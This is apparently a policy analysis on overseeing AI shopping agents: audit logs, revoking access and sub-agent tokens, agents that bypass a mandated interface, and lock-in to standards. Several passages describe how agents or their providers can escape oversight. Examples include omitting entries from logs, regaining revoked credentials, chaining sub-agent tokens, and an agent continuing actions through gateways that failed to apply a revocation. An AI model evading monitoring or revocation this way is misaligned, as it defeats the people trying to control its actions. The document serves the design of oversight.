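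Agent Flight Recorder, a similar system, took about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) to record an action, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes compared with 272. It groups records into batches and posts a fingerprint of each batch to a public blockchain, which cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheap network. In tests, it detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to present a second version of the log. Linking entries to one another without posting fingerprints missed changes to the last entry and could not detect a second version. Most of the test workloads were artificial, and the cost depends on cryptocurrency prices.

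At Brazil's scale of 10 billion requests a week, those figures imply about five terabytes of records and $230,000 in blockchain fees weekly, excluding storage of the requests' full contents. Batches ten times larger would cut the fees to a tenth but give a provider more time to tamper with recent entries before posting their fingerprint. Either way, the cost seems manageable for a large industry.

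None of this proves that a log is complete. Zhao's proof compares two possible histories. In one, an agent sends three emails, all with approval, and logs them. In the other, it also sends a fourth without approval and leaves it out of the log. Both histories produce the same log with valid signatures, so an auditor who reads only that log can't safely conclude that a person approved every email. The claim is easier to disprove, because a mail server's record of the fourth email and a complete list of approvals that omits it would be enough.

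Racioppi acknowledges a version of this problem, in which an operator could suppress records before the outside service timestamps them. The design reduces the risk by having tools accept requests only from the proxy. That works inside a company that controls its tools, but the York sellers have no reason to accept requests only from one provider's proxy.

*Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in every one, only the software driving the agent wrote the record. According to Zhao, its experiments included 28 omissions and false entries in such logs. Linking the entries with hashes revealed none of the 28, while a log kept outside the agent's software revealed them all.

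One of the better arguments for a mandated interface is that the service automatically keeps a second record of the agent's actions, which an investigator can compare with the agent provider's log. An order that appears only in the seller's log, for example, suggests that the provider left it out or that someone else used the account. An order that appears only in the provider's log may be false, or the seller may have lost its copy. The comparison is much weaker if one company owns both the agent and the shop, and it covers only actions that pass through the interface.

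### The EU AI Act's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

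The duty will probably not apply to most consumer agents, because it depends on what a system is used for. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone high-risk uses. The duty would therefore cover an agent that a bank uses to decide who gets a loan, but normally not one that buys rail tickets or compares hotels. A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify, because the same product might both book holidays and rank job applicants.

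Article 12 also omits much that someone investigating an agent would want. It doesn't require linked hashes or a second record kept by another party, and Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. European and international logging standards were nearly finished in September 2026 and may add detail. A law mandating interfaces would still need its own requirement that services keep logs. The draft American AI AGENT Act puts its record-keeping duty on the agent and lets the user have the records deleted.

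### How much a supervisor should see

A full feed would send a supervisor every log entry within minutes. The supervisor could then spot an agent making the same faulty purchase at hundreds of shops, which no single shop would notice. Brazil has shown that such a feed is technically possible for metadata, although the industry body there does most of the work of running it. Dias and colleagues warn that these feeds strain a supervisor's staff, storage and security, and they found no financial authority that had built its own advanced tools for the purpose.

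Privacy is the more serious objection. Bank supervisors watch one industry, whereas a full feed from agents could show every kind of service a person's agent had contacted, even if it left out the contents of requests. Criminals would want to steal that information, and a future government might use it for purposes nobody had agreed to.

Aggregate counts carry much less risk. Each large service could report daily how many requests it received from each agent provider, how many it refused and why, and how many purchases users disputed. If refusals for one provider rose from 1% to 20% in a day, the supervisor would know to investigate. Services would have to leave out very small counts, since a report of one request to a small clinic might identify the patient. Aggregates would also miss the York double purchase, because each seller would report one normal sale.

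With access on request, the services keep the logs, and a supervisor asks for the entries connected to an incident. Agent Flight Recorder limits what the supervisor sees by encrypting each entry with a different key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. This protection fails if someone obtains the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order. Access on request also requires the service to cooperate and to have kept the logs, because a fingerprint on a blockchain can't restore a lost record.

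Combining aggregates with access on request is probably best. Supervisors would use the aggregates to decide where to look, and a compulsory retention period would keep the entries available. They could receive a full feed only for high-risk activity, such as large payments, or for a fixed period during a serious incident. Dias and colleagues advise authorities with limited capacity to begin with the largest participants, which would also spare small shops at first.

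The entries need some protection from the services that hold them. In the York case, both sellers recorded permission P-204 and the same parent agent, so they could combine their logs and recognise a shared customer. Giving each seller different codes for the permission and the parent would prevent this, but an investigator would then need the issuer of the codes to match them.

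## Cutting off an agent's access

Suppose Example Travel's agent, which bought two tickets to York for a user who wanted one, starts making the same mistake for thousands of people. Several parties could intervene, but each would stop something different.

| Action | Who decides | How the decision travels | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing consent | The user | Between the provider and the service, starting with whichever the user tells | The agent's work for other users and at other services |
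| Blocking an agent | A service | It usually stays within that service | The agent's work everywhere else |
| Cancelling a token | The token's issuer, which may be the service itself | To every server that accepts the token | Use of other tokens, and of this one at servers that have not heard |
| Removing a provider | A directory operator or regulator | Through the directory entries and certificates that services check | Access at services that have not checked, and outside the interface |
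| Suspending the agent channel | A service | One setting at that service | The website, including agents that use it as a person would |

Withdrawing consent protects one user. In the York case, that user would have to tell both sellers, or rely on the provider at fault to pass the message on. Removing the provider protects everyone but also stops its agents that work properly. Suspending the whole channel stops other companies' agents too, so it makes sense mainly when a service can't tell which agents are dangerous.

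Cancelling a token may not keep an agent out for long. South points out that a compromised agent may keep its registration and trust relationships after someone revokes its credentials. It could then obtain new credentials. Cutting off the agent permanently therefore also requires removing its registered identity from every system that recognises it.

### Token life and the cost of delay

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two kinds of token. Self-contained tokens carry their own permissions and expiry time. A service such as a ticket seller can check one quickly without contacting the issuer, but it won't learn if the issuer has cancelled it. Other tokens only refer to a record that the issuer holds. The seller asks the issuer about the token on every request, so a cancellation takes effect at the next request. This adds a message each time,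 and if the issuer's system fails, the seller can't check these tokens.

Suppose an agent takes 60 actions a minute. A seller notices a problem and needs two minutes to decide to cancel the token, which the issuer has just renewed for ten minutes. If the seller checks tokens locally, the most the agent can do after detection is:

```
actions per minute x (decision delay + remaining token life)
= 60 x (2 + 10)
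= 720
```

If the seller checks every request with the issuer, the agent can take only the 120 actions that fit into the two-minute decision. The 720 figure is a worst case. If the cancellation comes at a random moment, the token has five minutes left on average, which allows 420 actions in total. These figures exclude what the agent did before anyone noticed, which could be far more.

A third option is to limit the number of actions per token. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) shows why this helps with fast agents. If a token only expires after a set time, the possible damage rises with the agent's speed, but a token good for 50 actions allows at most 50 after cancellation, however fast the agent works. In Parakhin's simulation, an agent performing 100 actions per unit of time carried out 6,000 unauthorised actions on a token that lasted 60 units, and 50 on a token limited to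 50 actions. These results follow from the chosen settings, so they illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence about real services.

| Arrangement | During the decision | After cancellation, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute token, checked locally | 120 | 600 | 720 |
| Five-minute token, checked locally | 120 | 300 | 420 |
| Token limited to 50 actions | 120 | 50 | 170 |
| Every request checked with the issuer | 120 | 0 | 120 |

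The 50-action token would make an honest agent renew about every 50 seconds, which seems tolerable for purchases. But if several sellers accept the same token, they have to share one count of the actions taken, or the agent could take 50 actions with each seller.

Once revoked tokens stop working promptly, most of the remaining delay comes from deciding whether to revoke them. A service could reduce that delay by automatically pausing an agent whose behaviour changes sharply and letting a person decide whether to restore its access.

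### Sub-agents with their own credentials

If the agent has created four sub-agents, each with its own ten-minute token and working at the same speed, the five together could take 3,600 actions after detection. This assumes that cancelling the parent's access also stops the sub-agents from renewing theirs; otherwise, there is no limit on the number of actions. Per-token action limits also add up, so five tokens good for 50 actions each allow 250 in total.

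Some token formats let an agent give a sub-agent a copy of its token with narrower permissions, without contacting the issuer. This is quick, but the issuer may not know the copy exists. South calls revocation in such chains largely unsolved, because there is no clear, immediate way to cancel copies that agents may have passed on again. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that expire after about five minutes unless agents refresh them. Refusing a refresh then stops a whole branch of sub-agents, but a branch with more levels can take longer to stop. If each level could issue a fresh five-minute token just before its own expired, three levels could keep working for 15 minutes. A rule that no sub-agent's token may outlast its parent's would prevent this.

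*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another method, "heartbeat" credentials. A parent agent must regularly prove that it is still running, and its sub-agents lose access soon after the proofs stop. This works well when the parent crashes or someone shuts it down, but a faulty parent that is still running could keep sending the proofs, so the issuer needs the power to reject them.

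Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential vault also makes revocation simpler, because the provider only has to cancel the reference an agent uses to call on the vault. But this relies on the provider, which usually controls the vault.

Cutting off access is harder when agents share a sub-agent. In an example from *VERA* (2026), a scheduling agent and a billing agent have both authorised the same task agent. If the user withdraws the scheduling agent's authority, the task agent should lose that permission but keep the one for billing. Shutting it down would interrupt legitimate work, but leaving it alone could let it finish the scheduling job under its billing permission. The service can tell the two jobs apart only if each request includes the permission it relies on, which is another reason to log that permission.

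### Withdrawn permissions in open banking

In UK open banking, banks cannot revoke a customer's consent on their own initiative, according to Open Banking's *Change and Communication Management*. They can refuse access to a firm, but only on much the same fraud-related grounds as under the EU's new regulation.

When a customer withdraws permission through either the bank or the provider, the other has to be told. By January 2022 the UK had finished standards for this "two-way notification of revocation", according to *Trustee Recommendation Roadmap completion 10 January 2022* (2022), a progress report on the country's open-banking programme. The standards allowed companies either to ask for changes periodically or to receive them as they happened, but the report listed implementation by the nine largest banks as deferred. If a provider asked for changes once an hour, an agent making 60 requests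 a minute could send up to 3,600 requests, which the bank should refuse, before the provider learned that the customer had withdrawn permission.

If an outside firm loses its authorisation for a role, Open Banking removes the apps the firm registered for that role. When the directory revokes an app's entry, it marks the app inactive, cancels the certificates it issued for the app and moves the app's keys to a store of inactive keys. It then publishes a new list of cancelled certificates "as close to real time as possible".

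That is a goal for publishing the list, with no numerical target, and it doesn't determine when each bank will check it. Open Banking's *OBIE approach and clarifications regarding adjustment period* explains that some certificates issued under the EU's identity rules show a firm's authorisations only as they stood on the day of issue. Each bank decides what else to check. A mandate for agents should instead set a maximum time between removal from the directory and refusal at every service. For agents that spend money, that maximum should probably be a minute or less.

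### Signals between companies

In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation approved three standards for sending such decisions between companies (OpenID Foundation, 2025). The Shared Signals Framework carries security messages between systems, and the other two define messages about changes to live sessions and to account security. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the session messages, which are designed to let companies reduce access for "human or robotic users". A further document, meant to make different companies' systems work together, is not final. After feedback in September 2026, its working group decided to revise it and restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

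These messages can spread a decision quickly, but confirmation that a message arrived does not prove that the agent has stopped. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that cancels all of a user's tokens at an issuer. A successful reply means only that cancellation has begun, and a notice of completion is optional. The issuer must cancel the long-lived refresh tokens, but it doesn't have to cancel access tokens already in use, because that may not be feasible if services check them locally. The request also names a user, not an agent, so someone who wanted to stop one shopping agent would be signed out of their own devices too.

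Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested whether a system that receives a cancellation of an agent's access also enforces it. They set up eight gateways, which are programs that check an agent's requests before passing them to tools. Two receivers passed cancellations to four gateways each. They then cut one receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver still accepted and stored each cancellation, so the cancellation looked successful to the sender. But its four gateways kept admitting the agent, and 112 of 225 calls changed files or database records, compared with none when the connection was working.

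The 112 were the calls assigned to the disconnected gateways, so the result doesn't show how often such faults happen in practice. It does show that half the system can fail to apply a revocation even when the sender sees every message delivered. In a further test, an AI agent chose its own next steps after the revocation. The working system refused all 31 of the agent's later calls, while the faulty one allowed 344, of which 145 had an effect. Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check finds no further effects during a set period. An agent directory could use the same test.

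### Completed actions and remembered data

Revoking an agent's access stops future requests but does not refund 720 purchases it has already made. Actions the agent has already requested may also take effect after its access is revoked. Suppose an agent reserves a hotel room and the hotel's system queues the booking for midnight. If the user cancels the agent's token at 11 p.m., the booking may still go through, because the hotel has already accepted the job and may not check the token again.

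In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) report a small set of tests on stopping an action that an agent had already scheduled. The action still went ahead when they only requested that the task stop, or only retired the authority behind it. It failed when they also added a block at the point where it would take effect. A mandate could require services to do the same by checking an agent's permission again just before they carry out a delayed purchase or payment.

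Cutting off an agent's access does not undo what it has already done. Chan and colleagues call systems for undoing actions "rollbacks" and note that they are useful even if few companies adopt them. A hotel can cancel a booking, but nobody can recall a private document that an agent has emailed to a stranger. Cutting off the agent can also make things worse if only the agent has a record of the bookings it made. The service should therefore still let the user find and cancel them.

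A user who revokes an agent's authority may still be legally responsible for what the agent does afterward. Blycha and colleagues point out that in common-law countries, revocation does not by itself release the user from dealings with someone who relied on that authority in good faith and had no notice of the change. If the user withdraws permission at noon and a hotel that hasn't been notified accepts a booking from the agent at 12:05, the user may owe the hotel. Fast, recorded notice protects both the user and the hotel.

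Data that an agent has already collected is harder to trace. FDX gives the example of a customer who disconnects a financial app from their bank after the app's agent has read six months of transactions. The app receives nothing new, but the agent's memory still holds summaries of the customer's spending. Ordinary apps keep data too, and a customer who disconnects a payment app probably doesn't expect it to delete their account number. But an agent's memory may mix facts from the bank with the agent's own conclusions, so deleting the original transactions can leave behind a conclusion such as "this customer is short of money".

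FDX leaves open whether industry standards or contracts and regulation should deal with this. A reasonable rule would require providers to label each memory with the source of its data, so they can find and delete everything derived from a withdrawn connection. The user could choose to keep some of it, such as records needed for tax. An inspector would still have trouble proving that a provider had deleted every copy.

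### Wrongful blocks and sudden stops

A ticket seller with its own shopping agent gains sales by blocking rival agents, and it can describe the block as a security measure. Even an honest seller may mistake a busy agent's traffic for an attack. Requiring the seller to prove misconduct before blocking an agent would protect providers whose agents behave properly, but it would also let a faulty agent keep buying until the dispute was resolved.

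It is better to let a service block an agent immediately, provided it tells the agent's provider and the regulator what the agent did. The block would then lapse after a few days unless the service supplied evidence to justify it. The US draft AI AGENT Act already requires platforms to explain security refusals, but a fixed end date would put more pressure on a service that is stalling.

Permanent removal from a directory deserves a slower process, because it can end a business. The FCA's register includes businesses that act on behalf of payment firms. When the FCA decides to remove one, the payment firm can challenge the decision in a tribunal. If it doesn't, the FCA updates the register once the time for a challenge has passed. An AI agent taking 60 actions a minute can't be left connected for that long, so the directory would also need a way to suspend it temporarily.

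The power to suspend also needs protection from misuse. Parecki warns that an attacker who could send mass cancellation requests could lock many people out, and recommends narrow credentials that let a caller cancel tokens only for its own users. A directory could also require two people to approve the suspension of a large provider. If the second approval took another minute, each agent could take 60 more actions, but the delay is probably worth it to avoid shutting out a million users by mistake.

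Suddenly stopping a widely used agent can do harm even when the decision is right. People who rely on it to pay rent or order medicine may not notice until a payment is late. The directory could start by blocking new customers, large payments and non-refundable purchases, while still letting the agent read accounts and cancel orders. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) applies a similar distinction when a system can't get up-to-date information on revocations. The system refuses high-consequence actions but can rely on stored information for a limited time, so a broken connection doesn't have to stop a harmless timetable search.

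Brexit shows how much work even a planned cut-off can take. UK firms lost the certificates they had used to identify themselves to banks. Finextra's *FCA changes open banking ID requirements for life after Brexit* reports that EU rules had accepted no other form of identification. According to Open Banking, the FCA's transition period for moving to alternatives ran to the end of June 2021. In a survey of 30 banks in Open Banking's *September 2020 eIDAS webinar QA recap* (2020), 15 expected to be able to move all outside firms to Open Banking's certificates immediately, but three needed more than six months. Ten expected customers to have to log in and authenticate fully again.

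Nobody can survey the services during an emergency, so the directory should run drills. It could register a test provider whose agent makes harmless requests, remove it without warning and time how long the last service takes to refuse it. Some drills should include a broken connection, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The directory should also measure how quickly services readmit the test provider, because a provider suspended by mistake keeps losing customers until they do.

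## Agents that do not use the mandated interface

An agent that can read a shop's web page, fill in an address and press "buy" doesn't need the shop's API. This is the most serious objection to copying open banking, because an overseer can't use a mandated interface to control agents that bypass it.

### Pages made for people

In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr give two reasons why popular services keep their APIs closed. One is the cost of writing and maintaining code for every connection between two services. The other is strategic, since users who can't easily take their data or contacts elsewhere tend to stay.

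Agents weaken both barriers. They can write the connecting code themselves, and where no API exists they can use the pages made for people. Older scraping scripts followed fixed steps and often broke when a page changed, whereas an agent can look at the new layout and find the button. Marro and Torr conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent can replicate any interaction a human can have with a computer.

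They welcome this as a way to free users from dominant platforms. But the same reasoning applies to a regulator who hopes to make an API the only way for agents to use a service. A shop with human customers can't take down the pages those customers use, and agents can use those pages too.

Their main evidence is WebArena, a benchmark that gives agents tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a forum. The best agents completed 8.87% of the tasks in March 2023 and 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. The test sites do not try to keep agents out, so the scores measure how well agents use web pages, not whether they can get into a shop that tries to block them.

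Products released since January are better evidence of what agents can do in practice. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that shops and books reservations, in September 2026. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by October. Meta's chief executive called shopping its top use. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, replied that few customers buy through outside agents because the experience is "still not great". Both executives have a commercial reason to make these claims, but agents that shop on ordinary websites are no longer experimental.

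### How open banking dealt with screen scraping

Banks have already faced this problem with budgeting apps. From September 2019, under the technical standards that accompanied the EU's PSD2, a bank could either build a dedicated interface or let outside firms use its customer pages. In both cases the firms had to identify themselves. The rules did not ban screen scraping outright, but they made scraping under a customer's name alone unlawful for the accounts they covered.

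A bank that built an interface also had to let outside firms return to its customer pages if the interface failed, for example if five requests in a row each went unanswered for 30 seconds. Firms using the customer pages still had to identify themselves, log the data they accessed and justify their access to the regulator on request. Regulators could exempt a bank from providing this fallback once its interface had proved reliable and was widely used. The new Payment Services Regulation imposes a stricter duty to use the interface.

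The UK applied the same standards, but the FCA gave firms about six more months, until March 2020, to finish the move. An immediate ban would have cut customers off from apps they relied on whenever a bank's interface wasn't ready. The UK's published totals count requests to the interfaces, so they don't measure how much scraping remains.

The change is less complete in the United States, where no comparable duty is in force. FDX reports that a majority of data-sharing connections in North America now use token-based interfaces that follow its standards. Access fees like JPMorgan's may slow the rest of the change, because firms pay to use the interface but not to log in with a customer's password.

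Both European transitions relied on firms that held licences and could lose them, so they are a less encouraging precedent for agents that people run themselves. FDX describes agents that use customers' passwords as an "agentic-era version" of screen scraping and notes that the customer may be the only person responsible for such an agent.

### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

Shops have no equivalent of these banking rules, so Amazon has tried to control agents through its terms, technical blocks and lawsuits. Its main opponent in court is Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

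Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not enter the Amazon store. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had refused to make its agent act transparently, as Amazon's terms require. Perplexity replied on its blog that people should be able to shop with their own assistant and that Amazon cared more about showing them ads (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

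In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's choice about whether to take part. The comparison fits a company that sells a shopping service under its own name, but it fits less well when software clicks buttons in a customer's own browser. Using that software is more like asking a friend to place an order.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In March 2026, the district court ordered Perplexity to stop. According to JOLT Digest, the court distinguished a user's consent from the platform's authorisation and found that Perplexity had lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew permission. The appeals court paused the order soon afterwards.

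On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the order. The hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Judge Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that on these facts it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access.

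Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. The company had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges doubted that customers would blame Amazon for an agent they had chosen themselves. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it was not Amazon's.

Smith limited the ruling to the record before the court and left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself would count as gaining access. An agent that logs in from its provider's servers might therefore carry more legal risk than one that runs in a user's browser. Under the ruling, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that agent providers could still face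 contract, tort or intellectual property claims.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

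For now, a shop in the court's western US territory can't rely on the hacking law to keep out an agent that works this way in a customer's browser. It can enforce its terms of service against customers by closing their accounts, but that punishes the people it wants to sell to. Lawmakers who want agents to use a particular interface would have to write that requirement into law.

The ruling didn't require Amazon to admit anyone, and on 20 September the company began blocking Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the app. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. At launch, Meta had said that anything users share goes into secure storage, where the agent can use passwords without seeing them.

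By late November the two companies were negotiating. Herrera reports that the main issues were advertising and how Muse would show search results. Amazon's advertising business brings in $68.6 billion a year, nearly a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product could bypass the ads. Jassy wants any outside agent to offer a "fair exchange of value".

The dispute shows that Marro and Torr go too far in calling access through human pages "effectively unavoidable". Amazon blocked Muse, one of the best-funded agents in the world, in the month of its release and got its maker to negotiate. But Muse is a famous product from a company that Amazon already deals with, whereas a fraudster running a private agent has no brand to protect and no interest in a deal. Blocking may therefore work best against the providers that a regulator could already supervise most easily.

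### How much an overseer would reach

A simple calculation shows how quickly coverage falls. The percentages are invented. Suppose that 60% of agents' actions take place at services the mandate covers, that 70% of those actions go through the interface, and that the service correctly identifies the agent in 90% of those cases. Oversight then reaches:

```
0.60 x 0.70 x 0.90 = 0.378, or about 38% of all actions
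```

People who intend harm have more reason to avoid the interface. If only 10% of harmful actions at covered services use it, and the other two percentages stay the same, the result is:

```
0.60 x 0.10 x 0.90 = 0.054, or about 5% of harmful actions
```

The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Change from the starting figures | All actions reached | Harmful actions reached |
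|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 5% |
| Services identify every agent on the interface | 42% | 6% |
| The mandate covers services with 80% of actions | 50% | 7% |
| Overall use of the interface rises to 90%, but harmful use stays at 10% | 49% | 5% |
| Harmful use of the interface rises to 50% | 38% | 27% |

Much current work on agent standards focuses on better identification, but this adds only one percentage point to the share of harmful actions that oversight reaches. Persuading additional honest providers to use the interface adds nothing. Large gains come only from changing the behaviour of people who would rather avoid the interface.

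The gap would also distort a regulator's statistics. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. On the starting figures, the regulator sees about 3,780 actions, five of them harmful. The apparent rate of harm is 0.14%, a seventh of the true rate of 1%. A regulator relying on the interface's logs might conclude that agents were safe enough to need less supervision.

However, some harm is accidental. The agent that bought two train tickets to York came from a provider with no reason to hide, and such agents would probably use the interface about as often as any others. If half of all harmful actions were mistakes of this kind and half were deliberate, oversight would reach about 22% of them. A mandate therefore looks more useful against mistakes than against deliberate harm.

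Nobody knows the real percentages, but a regulator could estimate some of them by asking a sample of volunteers to share what their agents did over a month and checking how much of it appears in the services' logs. Volunteers would tend to be honest users, so this would help estimate the 70% figure but hardly help with the 10% figure.

The UK AI Security Institute's October 2026 incident report describes conduct that no access scheme would govern, so the calculation would leave out some harm.

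### Making the interface worth using

FDX asks whether a more attractive API would be a more lasting solution to agents that use passwords than detection alone. It probably would be for legitimate agents. Detection has to improve whenever agents do, while an agent provider that gets fast, reliable and complete service from an interface has little reason to stop using it.

Marro and Torr suggest a low-effort way to move agents from web pages to the mandated interface. A shop could attach a label to its "submit order" button that names the matching API request and the details it needs. An agent that arrived at the page could then switch to the interface. Web pages currently have no standard way to state which actions an agent may take or how often, and Marro and Torr think this may lead owners to ban agents entirely. Signed agent traffic would also help, since a shop could offer the interface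 to agents that identify themselves.

But services may not want the interface to be attractive. If a shop earns money from advertisements on its pages and nothing from its API, it gains by making the API slow or leaving out the best prices. Lawmakers could copy the EU's rule that a bank's interface must perform at least as well as its online banking. They could also let shops recover the lost income, perhaps through a small commission on each order. Marro and Torr agree that agents should respect usage fees and limits, and that services may need new business models as human visits decline.

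The commission has to stay low, because any charge for using the interface makes the free pages more attractive, and this would affect smaller providers most. Charging for completed orders seems better than charging for each request, because searching is then free and the provider can include the charge in the price.

### Use duties and liability

Good service on the mandated interface does little to attract a provider that wants to avoid records, so a legal duty to use it is probably necessary too. This duty would be practical to enforce against companies such as Meta and Perplexity, which have offices, revenue and a reputation. A regulator could test their products by giving them shopping tasks and checking whether the orders appear in the interface's records.

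The duty to use the mandated interface should lapse when the interface fails. Otherwise a shop could push out rival agents by neglecting its API. PSD2's fallback is a good model because it let firms return to the bank's customer pages but still required them to identify themselves.

The law could also presume that a provider is at fault if its agent caused a loss by using web pages made for people when a working interface was available. A provider that had used the interface would have the service's logs to help defend itself. This would give honest companies a financial reason to use the interface without making every visit to a web page an offence. The presumption would have less effect on a shell company with no assets.

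Criminal liability would be a poor substitute. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes the brief it filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, warning that Amazon's reading of computer-crime law would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. For example, a reporter might use software to check whether a shop charges different customers different prices, and the shop would have reason to refuse permission. A law on agents should therefore impose liability for the loss someone causes, not for using software on a public page.

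### Accessibility tools and personal agents

A badly drafted use duty would also cover people with disabilities who rely on programs to operate web pages made for people. Screen readers read pages aloud to people who can't see them, and other tools let people click and type by voice. Technical defences can cause similar harm without any law. Marro and Torr warn that services may respond to agents with increasingly inaccessible CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software.

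If the law instead required assistive tools to identify themselves, a shop could infer from the label that its customer was disabled. Software that presents a page and carries out its user's own commands should be exempt from both the duty to use the mandated interface and any duty to identify itself.

The distinction is harder to apply to an agent that plans and completes a whole purchase for someone who can't easily use a website. That person may depend on the agent far more than other users do, and a shop's interface may omit a function they need, such as arranging help with a delivery. The agent could use the shop's ordinary web pages for that function, and its provider could keep the same records as for a purchase through the interface. Some dishonest providers would call their shopping agents accessibility tools. A regulator can judge a product by what it does, and any mislabelled agents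 it misses add little to a problem that the duty to use the interface can't fully solve anyway.

People who run their own agents would face a smaller version of the same burden. Someone whose home computer reorders groceries shouldn't need a lawyer, an audit or a company. They could manage free registration, which the draft AI AGENT Act might allow, but many hobbyists would never hear of it, and fining them would achieve little. The use duty could instead apply only to people who offer agents to others or whose agents exceed a set number of purchases a month. That limit would have to apply to the combined purchases of all the agents a person controls. Otherwise, a ticket reseller could avoid it by dividing purchases among a hundred agents.

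## Lock-in to a standard, a gatekeeper or a large firm

If the law makes most agent providers use one interface, its faults affect everyone. Economists call it lock-in when moving to another standard or supplier costs so much that people stay with a worse one. A mandate for agents could lock people in to an outdated standard, to the body that runs the directory and the tests, or to the few firms that can easily afford to comply. Reducing one of these risks can increase another. For example, frequent updates keep a standard modern, but small firms have to pay to implement each one.

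### Why two firms can stay with a worse standard

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each user as more people adopt it. Agent protocols have network effects because a shop gains more from supporting a protocol when more agents use it. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* draws on the economists Katz and Shapiro, who showed in 1985 that firms' choices about compatibility affect how hard it is for customers to switch. A firm with many users may keep its product incompatible with others so that users who leave lose access to the network.

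Network effects can also keep firms on an old standard that none of them likes. The economists Farrell and Saloner called this "excess inertia". Suppose a shop and an agent provider both use an old protocol, and each privately prefers a new one. The table shows invented figures for their yearly profits, in millions of pounds.

| | Provider stays | Provider moves |
|---|---|---|
| Shop stays | Both earn 5 | Shop earns 3, provider earns 1 |
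| Shop moves | Shop earns 1, provider earns 3 | Both earn 8 |

A firm that moves alone earns only 1, because it has paid for the change and can no longer connect to its partner. Both firms would gain by moving together. But the shop doesn't know what the provider prefers, and thinks there is a 40% chance that it will move. The shop's expected profits are:

```
moving:  0.4 x 8 + 0.6 x 1 = 3.8
staying: 0.4 x 3 + 0.6 x 5 = 4.2
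```

The shop therefore stays. If the provider has the same doubts about the shop, it stays too, and each earns 5 instead of the 8 it could have earned. With these figures, each firm would move only if it thought the other was more than about 44% likely to move.

The problem arises because each firm is unsure what the other prefers. If the shop knew that the provider also preferred the new protocol, it could safely move first, because the provider would earn 8 by following and only 3 by staying. A regulator can remove the doubt by setting a date on which everyone must move, so a mandate can cure excess inertia.

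A mandate that names the old protocol has the opposite effect. Suppose a firm pays a penalty of 4 for abandoning the mandated protocol. Moving together then leaves each firm with 4, less than the 5 it earns by staying. Both stay until the regulator changes the rule, even if they are certain of each other's preferences.

### Months for a protocol, years for a rule

That wait could be long compared with how quickly agent protocols change. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) names each version after the date of its last incompatible change, one that can stop older software from working with it. The first version is dated 5 November 2024, and its successors are dated 26 March, 18 June and 25 November 2025, and 28 July 2026. On average, a new version replaced the old one about every five months.

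The EU adopted PSD2 in 2015, but its technical standards on access did not take effect until September 2019. Its replacement has also been slow. According to Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026), the European Commission proposed the new package in June 2023 and the agreed texts came out in April 2026. PwC (2026) expects the package to apply 21 months after it enters into force, except for a few parts that will apply later.

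| Process | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four replacements of MCP | November 2024 | July 2026 | Under 21 months |
| PSD2, adoption to access standards | Late 2015 | September 2019 | Nearly 4 years |
| New EU payment rules, proposal to agreed text | June 2023 | April 2026 | Nearly 3 years |
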